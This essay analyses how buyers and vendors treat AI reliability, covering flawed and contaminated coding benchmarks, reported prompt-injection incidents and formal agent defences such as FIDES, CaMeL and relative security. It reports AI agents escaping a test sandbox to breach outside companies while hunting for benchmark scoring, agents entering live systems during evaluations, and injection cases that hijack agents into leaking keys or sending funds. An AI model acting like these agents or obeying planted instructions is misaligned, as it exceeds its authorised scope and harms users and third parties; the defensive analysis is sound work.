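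The evidence that organizations use Automated Reasoning checks comes from AWS, which sells them. *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* lists healthcare, finance, energy, insurance and education as industries where organizations use the checks. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 42% of those who answered used rule-based checks of any kind to evaluate their agents, well below the share who relied on people. Pan and colleagues attribute this to customer support, personnel work and compliance needing expertise that such checks can't capture, but AWS recommends its product for all three.

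## What buyers reward: benchmark scores, price and quick repairs

Companies that say in surveys that they want reliability still have to pick a model and pay for it, and usage records show which models they pick. These records can be used to test the simpler claim that customers choose models based on benchmark scores and prices, but they don't measure alignment.

### Which models companies use

Much of the evidence about this market comes from surveys, some of them run by investors with a stake in the results. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated that business spending on direct access to language models rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by midyear. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) cites that estimate but relies on usage records. Most of the records come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes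 developers' requests to hundreds of models, and the rest come from Microsoft's cloud. Three of the four researchers have ties to Microsoft or Amazon, both of which sell access to models.

Customers move to better models. The most popular model on OpenRouter usually keeps first place for only a few months, and none of the ten most popular models in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier. Prices for a given benchmark score also fell steeply, and customers responded by choosing models with higher scores. asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes a later article by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis that weights each model by the amount of text it processed. With this weighting, the median model's score on a combined benchmark index rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 by the end of the year.

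But price and benchmark scores leave a lot about buyers' choices unexplained. Open-source models, which any hosting company can run, cost about 90% less than closed models with the same score, yet they handle less than 30% of the text. Price seems to have a modest effect even when several hosts sell the same model. Demirer and colleagues tentatively estimate that a host that cuts its price by 10% gains only slightly more than 10% in usage.

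*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) gives a sharper example. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it cost more ($3 against $1.25 per million input tokens) and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4% against 72.9%). The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini, which Google had only just released, at first in a free version with a cap on use. But when Claude 3.7 came out, it took users mainly from the previous Claude, and rival companies' models had no obvious losses.

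Some customers don't switch models at all. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports the surprising finding that users often stay with older models, even though OpenRouter makes switching very easy. Testing a replacement may be expensive, or developers may have built their software around one model's behavior. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) also finds that old and new versions of hosted open-weight models remain in use at the same time, and suggests that existing integration influences which version customers choose.

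Fradkin's possible explanations for Claude's popularity are quality that benchmarks miss, the brand, and a better fit with coding tools. Some of the quality that benchmarks miss could be alignment in the everyday sense. A programmer will notice whether an agent makes the change she asked for and leaves her other files alone, and may pay more for one that does. She learns this by using the agent, much as Klein and Leffler's customers learn whether a hamburger tastes good, so she doesn't need a definition. The usage data are therefore evidence that buyers don't simply follow benchmark scores, but they give little support to the idea that buyers want precise definitions of alignment. A vendor that already earns a premium from its reputation may even have less reason to write one.

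### How vendors present a new model

A launch announcement usually opens with what the seller thinks customers care about most. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, begins by promising nearly the intelligence of the company's Fable 5 model "at half the price", and then claims the best results on two benchmarks. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) announces a coding model that scored 50.0% on FrontierCode, a test Cognition also developed, and came within a point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 "while being 64% cheaper".

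Scores also help sell products that work alongside models. Bito (2026), which sells a tool that gives coding agents information about a company's software, announced that the tool raised an agent's score on the SWE-bench Pro test from 43.6% to 60.8%. The evaluation focused on the test's five largest code collections.

Some customers test models themselves. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* quotes early users who say the model beat its competitors on their internal benchmarks and needed fewer tokens. A private test is harder for a vendor to game and closer to the customer's work, but other buyers can't see what it measured.

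### Faulty tests and their replacements

SWE-bench Verified was the standard coding test until early 2026. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real repair to an open-source program. The model reads a description of the problem and changes the code. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and everything else still works. OpenAI paid experts to select the tasks in 2024, and three of them reviewed each one.

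OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that one of its models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests were too narrow. One task's tests called a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Others were too broad and checked for repairs nobody had requested.

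OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. It used one model to probe three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for knowledge of the tasks. Each could reproduce at least some of the original repairs or task descriptions, in some cases word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro.

There are about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the test, which OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. But the websites All Things How and gmagazine list Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 88.6% and Opus 5 at 96.0%, respectively. If the second figure covers all 500 tasks, Opus 5 failed only 20, so it passed at least about 62 of the flawed ones. It may have guessed or memorized what the tests required. Either way, the last few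 points on the scale are weak evidence of how well the model would repair a customer's software.

SWE-bench Pro lasted only a few months as the recommended replacement. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the non-profit Center for AI Safety explains that it moved its public dashboard to the new test as developers were doing the same. The best scores on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a second audit, in July 2026. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and engineers, reviewing separately, judged 249 broken. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests rejected correct repairs, while others accepted incomplete ones. An independent audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.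 The auditor had written to the maintainers and received no reply.

A seller can also choose which score to publish. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before it released Llama 4, and that the site let selected companies withhold the scores of variants they didn't release. If 27 variants are equally good and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but they also submitted their own variants to measure the advantage.

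These discoveries undermined particular tests, but vendors still sell models on their scores. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 5 led with other benchmarks. Cognition replaced FrontierCode 1.1 with version 2.0 within three months, and its *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports that the same SWE-2 model scored 50.0% on the old version and 24.1% on the new one. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test built from private company code, which models are less likely to have seen, but the test has only ten tasks. Vendors have responded much as the early designers of TLS did, by patching each flaw and keeping the method. One difference is that OpenAI, a seller, paid for both audits and published results that made its own past scores look less impressive.

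### After the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and had switched off the filters that normally block this. According to Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, the models escaped from the restricted test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that they also got into a customer's account on Modal, a cloud service.

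Monroy (2026), in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, describes the models as searching for the answers to a benchmark. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the agents' records and concluded in August that their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. On either account, the agents went far outside their authorized scope.

Press reports suggest that OpenAI's sales rose, whereas they might have suffered if customers punished such failures. On August 13 the Business Times put the company's annualized revenue at more than $40 billion. On September 29 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion.

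These figures can't isolate customers' reaction to the breach. Both appeared after OpenAI had admitted responsibility on July 21, so neither is a clean baseline. They also may not measure the same thing. OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. If customers worth $2 billion a year had left in protest while other business added $32 billion, the total would still have risen by $30 billion. Companies with annual contracts also could not easily have left within two months.

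Customers also had a reason to stay. The breach happened in an internal test with the filters off, and the victims were outsiders, so a company using OpenAI's product to answer correspondence could reasonably think its own risk had hardly changed. Mondaq quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok, who called the harm to third parties "a classic externality". Economic theory predicts that buyers will demand too little protection against such harm.

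The incident does not seem to have led to any well-known cancelled contract or procurement freeze, but companies seldom announce such decisions, so this is weak evidence. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that Hugging Face, the injured party, asked for complete records of what the agents had done and for computing capacity worth $100 million. OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27. Hugging Face could demand this evidence and compensation without defining what a well-behaved agent is.

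Companies that followed the legal advice in Mondaq would come closer to asking for a property. They would revise their contracts with AI vendors to cover containment, emergency shutdown, human approval for privileged actions, and indemnities. Approval for privileged actions is an interface property, and a contract could make it exact by listing those actions. It could also make containment exact by stating which connections the system must never be able to make. But this is advice to buyers, and the standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic contain nothing similar.

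Another vendor, Cognition, evidently saw no commercial risk in advertising its model's hacking ability. Four months after the breach, its announcement of SWE-2.1 presented better performance at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities as a notable improvement.

### Benchmarks as drafts of definitions

As with prompt injection, customers could not buy a guarantee that a model would stay within their intentions, so their choice between Claude and Gemini can't show whether they would have paid for one.

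A benchmark may also be the first draft of a definition. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* counts a task as resolved only if the tests that failed on the original code now pass and the tests that passed before still do. This rule defines the failure event exactly, and the share of resolved tasks is the measure. The audits then found where the rule differed from what people meant by a correct repair. Cryptographers similarly revised their definition of encryption after users kept relying on encryption for a property the definition didn't include.

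The benchmark had left out another of the four parts, the powers of the system and its environment. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. A definition would have had to specify whether a model may read those histories. In the July breach, the models looked outside the test for help with it, which raised the same question on a much larger scale.

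So far, though, benchmark designers have responded mainly with new tasks. OpenAI's general goal, stated in its audits, is that tests should fully verify the requested function and ignore irrelevant details, but no finite set of tests can do that for every input. Even if a coding benchmark were turned into a definition of correct code, that definition would not cover honesty or authorized scope.

Regulated industries may buy differently, because a bank or hospital has to justify its choice of system to a regulator, who may not accept a coding score and a low price as reasons. Law, health, finance and all other uses make up only about a fifth of the text that OpenRouter handles, while programming makes up nearly half and role-play and technology about 15% each. Many of OpenRouter's customers are also young companies. Microsoft's records probably include more established firms and show many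 of the same patterns, but they cover a restricted set of models.

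## Incident reports: what prompt injection has cost so far

In the earlier hypothetical example, a guaranteed design became a better buy than a patch only when each failure cost the company more than $600,000. Prompt injection could cause real losses of the same kind, but few of the published cases involve losses. Many are attacks that researchers carried out as demonstrations, or flaws they reported before any known abuse.

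### Demonstrations and reported flaws

Researchers seem to have little trouble hijacking agents. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and another poisoned an agent's memory. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly mentions an experiment in which a single malicious email got a model to give away SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other computers) in up to 80% of trials.

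Vendors also attack their own products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test on Atlas, the company's AI browser. A user with a malicious email in their inbox asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read the email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. This was a demonstration and harmed no one, but an attacker could do real damage the same way.

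The ForcedLeak flaw came closer to causing a loss. It affected Agentforce, a Salesforce platform for agents that work with a company's customer records. The security firm Noma disclosed it in September 2025, with a severity rating of 9.4 out of 10. An outsider could hide instructions in a sales-enquiry form, and the text would sit in the customer database until an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry. The agent would then also follow the hidden instructions and send customer data to an outside server.

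In ForcedLeak, data went to a domain on Salesforce's list of trusted domains. The domain had expired, and the researchers had re-registered it for about five dollars. "Send data only to addresses on this list" is an exact interface property, and the leak did not violate it. The property didn't cover who owned the domain, which was what customers cared about. O'Reilly presents ForcedLeak as the most instructive example from a period when "production systems started getting hit". However, it was a researchers' disclosure, so it is evidence of exposure but doesn't establish that anyone lost data.

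### The altered Cline release

Cline is an AI coding agent whose command-line version had about 90,000 downloads a week, according to a report collected by the AI Incident Database. Its maintainers used a second agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the problem reports users post on GitHub. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* explains that any GitHub user could start this second agent by posting a report, and that the agent had permission to run commands and edit files. An attacker could therefore take control of the agent by writing instructions in a report's title.

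The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw. He writes in *Clinejection* that it would have let an attacker send malware to millions of developers between December 21, 2025 and February 9, 2026. According to a timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Cline ignored Khan's last email on February 7. Khan published his findings two days later, and Cline fixed the flaw about 30 minutes after that, partly by deleting the vulnerable workflows.

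But Cline had failed to revoke one of the exposed credentials, according to isotope13's *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw*. On February 17 someone used it to publish an altered version of Cline that also installed an unrelated agent called OpenClaw. StepSecurity, whose software monitors new releases, flagged the altered version after 14 minutes. It stayed available for about eight hours, and users downloaded it about 4,000 times before Cline replaced it and revoked the credential.

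Cline and StepSecurity disagree about how serious the incident was. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) points out that OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project and concludes that "No malicious code was delivered". Cline also reported that nobody had accessed user data. StepSecurity warned that OpenClaw keeps running after a user removes Cline, and that it could have exposed passwords and cloud credentials on machines that build software.

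Suppose that each download took an engineer one hour to clean up, at $100 an hour. The total loss would be a substantial $400,000, but no single user would have lost enough to justify an expensive guarantee. Cline's users would also have borne nearly all of the loss, although Cline had chosen to run the vulnerable agent.

### The wallet that Grok controlled

The clearest financial loss involved xAI's chatbot Grok and Bankr, a service whose agent makes cryptocurrency transfers. Bankr had automatically created a wallet for Grok's account on X. In May 2026 an attacker sent the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its transfer tools, then used a coded message to get the two agents to transfer its tokens. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the stolen tokens at $150,000 to $200,000.

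According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr reported that about 80% of the funds had been returned and that the rest, which would be worth $30,000 to $40,000, was in dispute. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet, so it isn't obvious who the victim was.

The full sum is between $125,000 and $600,000, the range in which the hypothetical company would buy a patch. The disputed part is too small to justify even a patch.

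### How large the total might be

Confirmed losses from prompt injection are very small beside AI companies' revenue. OpenAI alone takes in $200,000 in less than three minutes, based on the revenue of $40 billion a year that the Business Times reported in August 2026. If 99 similar thefts stay hidden for each public one, the total would be $20 million, or 0.05% of that revenue. If 9,999 stay hidden, it would be $2 billion, or 5%. Nobody knows how many stay hidden, so any estimate of total losses that starts from a few public cases is mostly an assumption about the hidden ones.

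A buyer compares its own possible loss with the price of protection, so revenue is also the wrong measure for it. Even if total losses are small, a few companies could still have enough at risk that they should pay for a guarantee.

Incident databases don't supply the missing number. They depend largely on published reports, and several reports may describe the same event. The AI Incident Database lists articles about the altered Cline release from StepSecurity, another security firm and Cline, so a count of articles would include that event at least three times. The OECD's monitor labels its summary of the Grok theft as AI-generated. Adding up headline figures would also include the full $150,000 or more taken in that theft, although most of the money came back.

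Google researchers looked for actual attacks by searching Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases typical of prompt injection. They then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage belonged naturally on its page, and people checked the results. The phrase search would not have been enough on its own, because most of the matches were articles about prompt injection.

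Many of the real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI systems stay away. A few aimed to steal data or delete a reader's files, but these were crude, and some looked like experiments by website owners. The number classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, the number would triple in a year.

Google did not publish the counts behind this 32% rise, so it is unclear whether the rise exceeds chance variation. A rise from 25 pages to 33 would be about the size of chance variation, while a rise from 2,500 to 3,300 would be about ten times as large. The figure also covers attempts, and Google considered a typical file-deleting injection unlikely to succeed. The archive leaves out most social media, where the attack on Grok took place, and private email, where the attack on Atlas would have taken place. Google expects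 attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated, and *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for them.

### Why losses may stay hidden

A hijacked agent uses its own credentials, so its actions can look normal. An agent that exceeds its authority without any attacker can be hard to detect for the same reason. In October 2026 India's computer emergency agency, Cert-In, announced that AI developers had told it of cases where their models, during research and evaluations, got into Indian organizations' live systems and read business records, including personal data. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* reports that none of the affected organizations had noticed. The developers found the intrusions in internal reviews and disclosed them voluntarily.

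Even when someone notices a loss, the cause can be hard to identify. Prompt injection exposed Cline's credential, but the altered release appeared eight days after Cline had fixed that flaw, and revoking the credential would have prevented the release. Analysts could reasonably disagree about whether to blame the agent or poor credential handling. They could also blame prompt injection for a loss it didn't cause. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a case in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. The agent apparently carried out that attack itself, so the case shouldn't count as a loss from prompt injection.

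Vendors also control much of the information. A vendor that finds a flaw, or pays an outside researcher for reporting one, can often fix its own servers without telling customers. When OpenAI updated Atlas after its internal tests, a spokesperson declined to say whether successful attacks had measurably fallen, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. Data-protection laws require companies to report some breaches, but a theft of cryptocurrency or an altered software release may involve no personal data.

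Buyers who hear of few losses may conclude the risk is low. O'Reilly's article calls this the normalization of deviance, where each day without an incident makes the next risky connection feel safer.

### What vendors and governments ask for

In its post on Atlas, OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company promises to find and repair weaknesses faster. It trained a language model to attack Atlas by trial and error. The model proposes an injection, a simulator shows how Atlas's agent would respond, and the model revises the injection, several times if necessary. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the successful attacks and adjusts the safeguards around it.

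OpenAI's process resembles Bill Bryant's play about Kerberos, in which one character proposes security designs and another finds flaws in them. OpenAI has automated both roles and expects the attacker to keep finding flaws. Its stated goal is for users to trust the agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", but no test could confirm that it has met this goal. Google likewise describes its defences for Gemini as a "layered security approach".

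The UK's National Cyber Security Centre comes closer to asking for a property. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, one of its technical directors, explained why he expects no complete fix inside the model. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a command, the visitor can type something that the database will execute. Developers prevent this by writing the command in advance with a gap for the visitor's text, and the database treats whatever fills the gap as data. A language model has no such gap, because it predicts the next token from all the text it has received, regardless of who wrote it.

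He therefore wants ordinary software to limit what the system can do. He approves of a rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista, that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An agent that reads email from strangers could then do only what a stranger may do. A developer could make this interface property exact by listing each person's privileges and deciding how to handle documents with several authors. The post also recommends layers of defense, such as marking outside text and logging suspicious activity, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if the remaining risk is too high.

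Attackers began using SQL injection in the 1990s, and the attacks peaked around 2010, according to the post. Safer defaults became common only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. If prompt injection follows the same course, most of the losses that create demand are still to come.

Agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint advice on AI agents on April 30, 2026 (NSA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) mainly recommends layers of defense, including input filters, monitoring, adversarial tests and human approval for actions with serious consequences. It warns that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

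Some of its recommendations are exact, and several of these rely on cryptography. Agents should authenticate each other with TLS, accept only signed commands, and prove that they are running unmodified code. These requirements verify an agent's identity and software, but they would not stop a prompt injection, because it changes neither. The agencies also ask for hard limits on what an agent may do, but leave each organization to write them.

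They also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that follows this advice may never suffer a large loss, but it gives up the value of using agents for other tasks, and no incident database records that cost. In the worked example, the guaranteed design cost $60,000 a year more than the patch, including the value of the work it couldn't do. If that design made an additional $200,000 of sensitive work safe enough to hand over, the company would have reason to buy it even if it had never been attacked.

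## Formal security properties for agents: what they prove and what they cost

The government agencies that asked for hard limits on agents left each organization to write its own, but computer scientists have tried to write general ones. Some of their definitions are as exact as the forgery game for message authentication codes, and some come with computer-checked proofs. Most designs that meet these definitions complete fewer tasks.

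### Noninterference and the calendar assistant

Noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982, is the classical way to say that a system keeps a secret. Let s be the user's secret data, a everything the attacker sends to the agent, and Obs(s, a) everything the attacker then observes, such as the emails it receives. The agent satisfies noninterference if

Obs(s₁, a) = Obs(s₂, a) for all secrets s₁ and s₂ and every input a

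The attacker then learns nothing about s, whatever it sends. The definition depends only on whether two observations are the same, so, like the forgery game, it does not depend on what messages mean.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses a calendar assistant to show why noninterference is too strong. The assistant answers meeting requests from anyone who emails. If a stranger asks about Tuesday at three, and that hour is free in calendar s₁ but taken in calendar s₂, the assistant replies "yes" with s₁ and "no" with s₂. The stranger observes different replies, so the assistant violates noninterference even though it is working as intended. To satisfy the definition, it would have to give the same answer whatever the calendar contained.

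The traditional remedy is declassification, which adds a list of what the system may release. Somebody has to write that list for each task, and it doesn't separate disclosures the user wanted from those an injection added.

### Labels on data: FIDES

Microsoft researchers took a different approach in FIDES, which attaches labels to data and checks them before the agent acts. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize her recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One of the emails comes from an attacker and tells the agent to forward the top message in her mailbox to an outside address. FIDES handles the request as follows:

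1. Each piece of data carries two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists the people who may read it.
2. When a model or tool combines data, the software combines the labels. The result is untrusted if any ingredient was, and only people who may read every ingredient may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one email, and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.
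3. The planner, which decides what the agent does next, doesn't see the untrusted emails. The software stores them in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names.
4. The planner can ask a second, "quarantined" model to read a variable. This model has no tools, and constrained decoding can limit its answer to "yes" or "no", so an injection can at worst produce the wrong one.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy.

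Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two policies that they consider sufficient for most practical cases. The trusted-action policy permits a tool call only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it. The permitted-flow policy lets the agent send data only to people who are allowed to read it. Calls with serious consequences must satisfy the first policy, and calls that send data out must satisfy at least one of the two.

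The planner may also open a variable and read the emails, but FIDES then treats every later decision as untrusted. The planner can still send the summary to the manager if he is allowed to read all the emails, but it can't forward anything confidential to the attacker. FIDES thus guarantees that every call that runs satisfies the policy, provided the labels are right.

The labels track data as it moves, but they miss information that the agent reveals through its choice of action. In Dongol's example, a plan queries the quarantined model and then sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public, so either message passes the check. But an injection can make the answer depend on the user's private notes, and the message then reveals one bit of information about them.

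### Plans made before reading: CaMeL

FIDES and CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, both build on a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. CaMeL is stricter than FIDES because the planning model never sees what the tools return. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, use a request to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. Someone has planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outsider. With a single agent, CaMeL would work like this:

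1. The planning model sees only the request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program that queries the database, has the result summarized and sends the summary to Julie.
2. A separate program, the interpreter, runs these steps and keeps the results away from the planning model.
3. The quarantined model reads the applicant data, including the planted instruction. It may write a false summary, but it has no tools, and no step in the program sends email.
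4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), this also blocks attacks that leave the steps alone but alter a recipient's address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the guarantee in steps 1 to 3 control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the tool calls in its plan, and the plan depends only on trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which branch the agent takes, but can't add a branch.

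They then split the same work among three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One queried the database, a second coordinated, and a third sent messages. The coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The planted instruction was now part of a trusted request, so the third agent's planning model added an email to the outsider.

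The system violated the definition even though each agent in it satisfied it. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that the same failure is possible in almost any system where agents delegate to each other and some tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents separately. A customer who builds a system from agents that each come with a guarantee would also need a guarantee for the connections between them. Similarly, the proofs for individual TLS handshakes did not rule out an attack on their interaction.

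### Leaks that an injection adds

Dongol's definition, relative security, is an attempt to permit the calendar assistant's replies and still forbid theft. He considers agents that fix a plan before reading anything untrusted and carry it out under a monitor, software that allows or denies each tool call. He compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it has is already a leak of the reference agent. In simplified form, for any two secrets s₁ and s₂:

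if Obs_agent(s₁, a) ≠ Obs_agent(s₂, a) for some input a, then Obs_ref(s₁, a′) ≠ Obs_ref(s₂, a′) for some input a′

The attacker may need a different input, a′, to get the information from the reference agent. Nobody has to write a list of permitted disclosures, because the agent's behaviour without injections determines what it may disclose. Three of Dongol's examples show how this works.

In the leaky summariser, Alice asks for a summary of an email. Her agent has looked up her account number and can fetch web pages. The email comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's server with the account number in the address. If the model obeys, account numbers 1111 and 2222 lead to different requests, so the attacker can tell them apart. The plan doesn't fetch any pages, so the reference agent reveals nothing to the attacker, whatever the email says. Alice's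 agent is not relatively secure because it can leak information that the reference agent doesn't.

In the meeting-reply example, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker writes "send your calendar" without requesting a meeting, and the model obeys. The agent is still relatively secure against this injection, because the attacker could have obtained the same calendar by requesting a meeting.

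In the reset code example, the agent also holds a private code for another purpose. The attacker now writes an email asking the agent to include this code in its reply. No email would get the reference agent to send the code, so relative security fails.

The definition is far from "does what the user intends". In the meeting reply, the agent passes even though it followed a stranger's instruction and sent a calendar that Alice had not authorized it to send in that case.

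Relative security also limits which secrets an attacker can tell apart, but not how quickly. Suppose an agent's task is to say whether a guess at a four-digit PIN is right, and an injection makes it send the PIN itself. The reference agent also lets an attacker tell any two PINs apart, by guessing one of them, so the injected agent counts as relatively secure, even though an attacker restricted to guessing might need thousands of attempts. Dongol adds a uniform version of the definition, which the injected agent fails, in which a′ may depend on a but not on the secrets.

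### The fence theorem

A fence is a monitor that takes away certain tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. In the leaky summariser, it would take away the tool for fetching pages. The model could still try to fetch the attacker's page, but the monitor would refuse, and the attacker would see nothing. Dongol proves that an agent with a fence is relatively secure, whatever its plan, under these conditions:

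- The fence covers every tool that an injection can call, and no later input gives those tools back.
- Each injection makes a single tool call. An injection that runs a whole program could instead alter a value that the plan sends later.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. What it puts in a call may depend on the secrets, but when it makes the call may not.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the messages that reach it, but not their timing or any refusals. A difference in the number of messages does not by itself count as a leak.

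This version covers agents that eventually finish their work. It extends to agents that run indefinitely if the model can't keep obeying injections forever.

The proof compares the two agents step by step. Whenever the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor silently refuses it, and the reference agent waits. At every other step both agents act identically, so the attacker sees the same messages from both. The proof doesn't depend on which texts the model mistakes for instructions, so it covers injections nobody has thought of yet. A restriction that took effect only after the first untrusted read would leave a gap in which an injected call could succeed.

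Dongol judged 25 small agents in this way. Ten are secure, nine leak, and the verdict on the other six depends on details such as whether the attacker can see refusals. Most of the secure verdicts cover only the attack in the example. The whole theory is about 31,600 lines long in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks mathematical proofs. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, helped generate the proofs. If AI makes such proofs easier to write, vendors will spend less to show that a product meets a definition, but someone still has to choose the definition.

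Isabelle can't check whether a deployed product matches the formal model. Dongol lists seven assumptions about the product, including that a new session clears everything retained from untrusted content. A known attack on ChatGPT violated that assumption. A web page or document got ChatGPT to save an instruction in its long-term memory, and ChatGPT then loaded the instruction into later conversations.

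The definition also doesn't cover hijacking, where an injection makes the agent act without revealing anything. It would exclude the theft from Grok's wallet, because the attacker wanted tokens, not information. It provides no probabilistic guarantees, such as "fails less than once in a million attempts". And it excludes the ordinary design of a tool-using agent, in which the model chooses every call as it goes along, because such an agent has no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow.

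Finally, a monitor that refuses every call passes automatically. The reference agent runs under the same monitor, so neither agent reveals anything or gets anything done. Cryptographers deal with the same problem by separately requiring that the intended recipient can decrypt the message. For an agent, someone has to separately measure how many tasks it still completes.

### The cost in completed tasks

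The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, with planted injections. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, report that CaMeL completes 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and uses about 2.8 times as much text. In the earlier example, a guaranteed design that lost 4% of an agent's tasks was the better choice when each failure cost more than $600,000. CaMeL completes 8.3% fewer tasks than the undefended agent, which would raise that threshold to about $1 million.

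Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a larger loss on AssetOpsBench, a test in which several agents cooperate. Giving each agent CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average reduction was 13.4 points. Separating instructions from data between agents lowered the share for those two by less than one further point. More capable models seem to write better plans in advance, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

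*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that enforces rules written in Datalog, a logical query language. One rule blocks any message to an outsider that carries sensitive data and was influenced by untrusted input. FORGE records which events could have influenced which others, so it can apply the rule even when the influence is indirect. Its guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts.

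In a small test, a GPT-4.1-mini agent with only a written instruction not to leak data sent top-secret merger plans to an attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, it did not send them in any trial and still completed the legitimate task every time. Palumbo and colleagues then compared several defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. They added each defence to a simple precaution that repeats the user's request after every batch of tool results.

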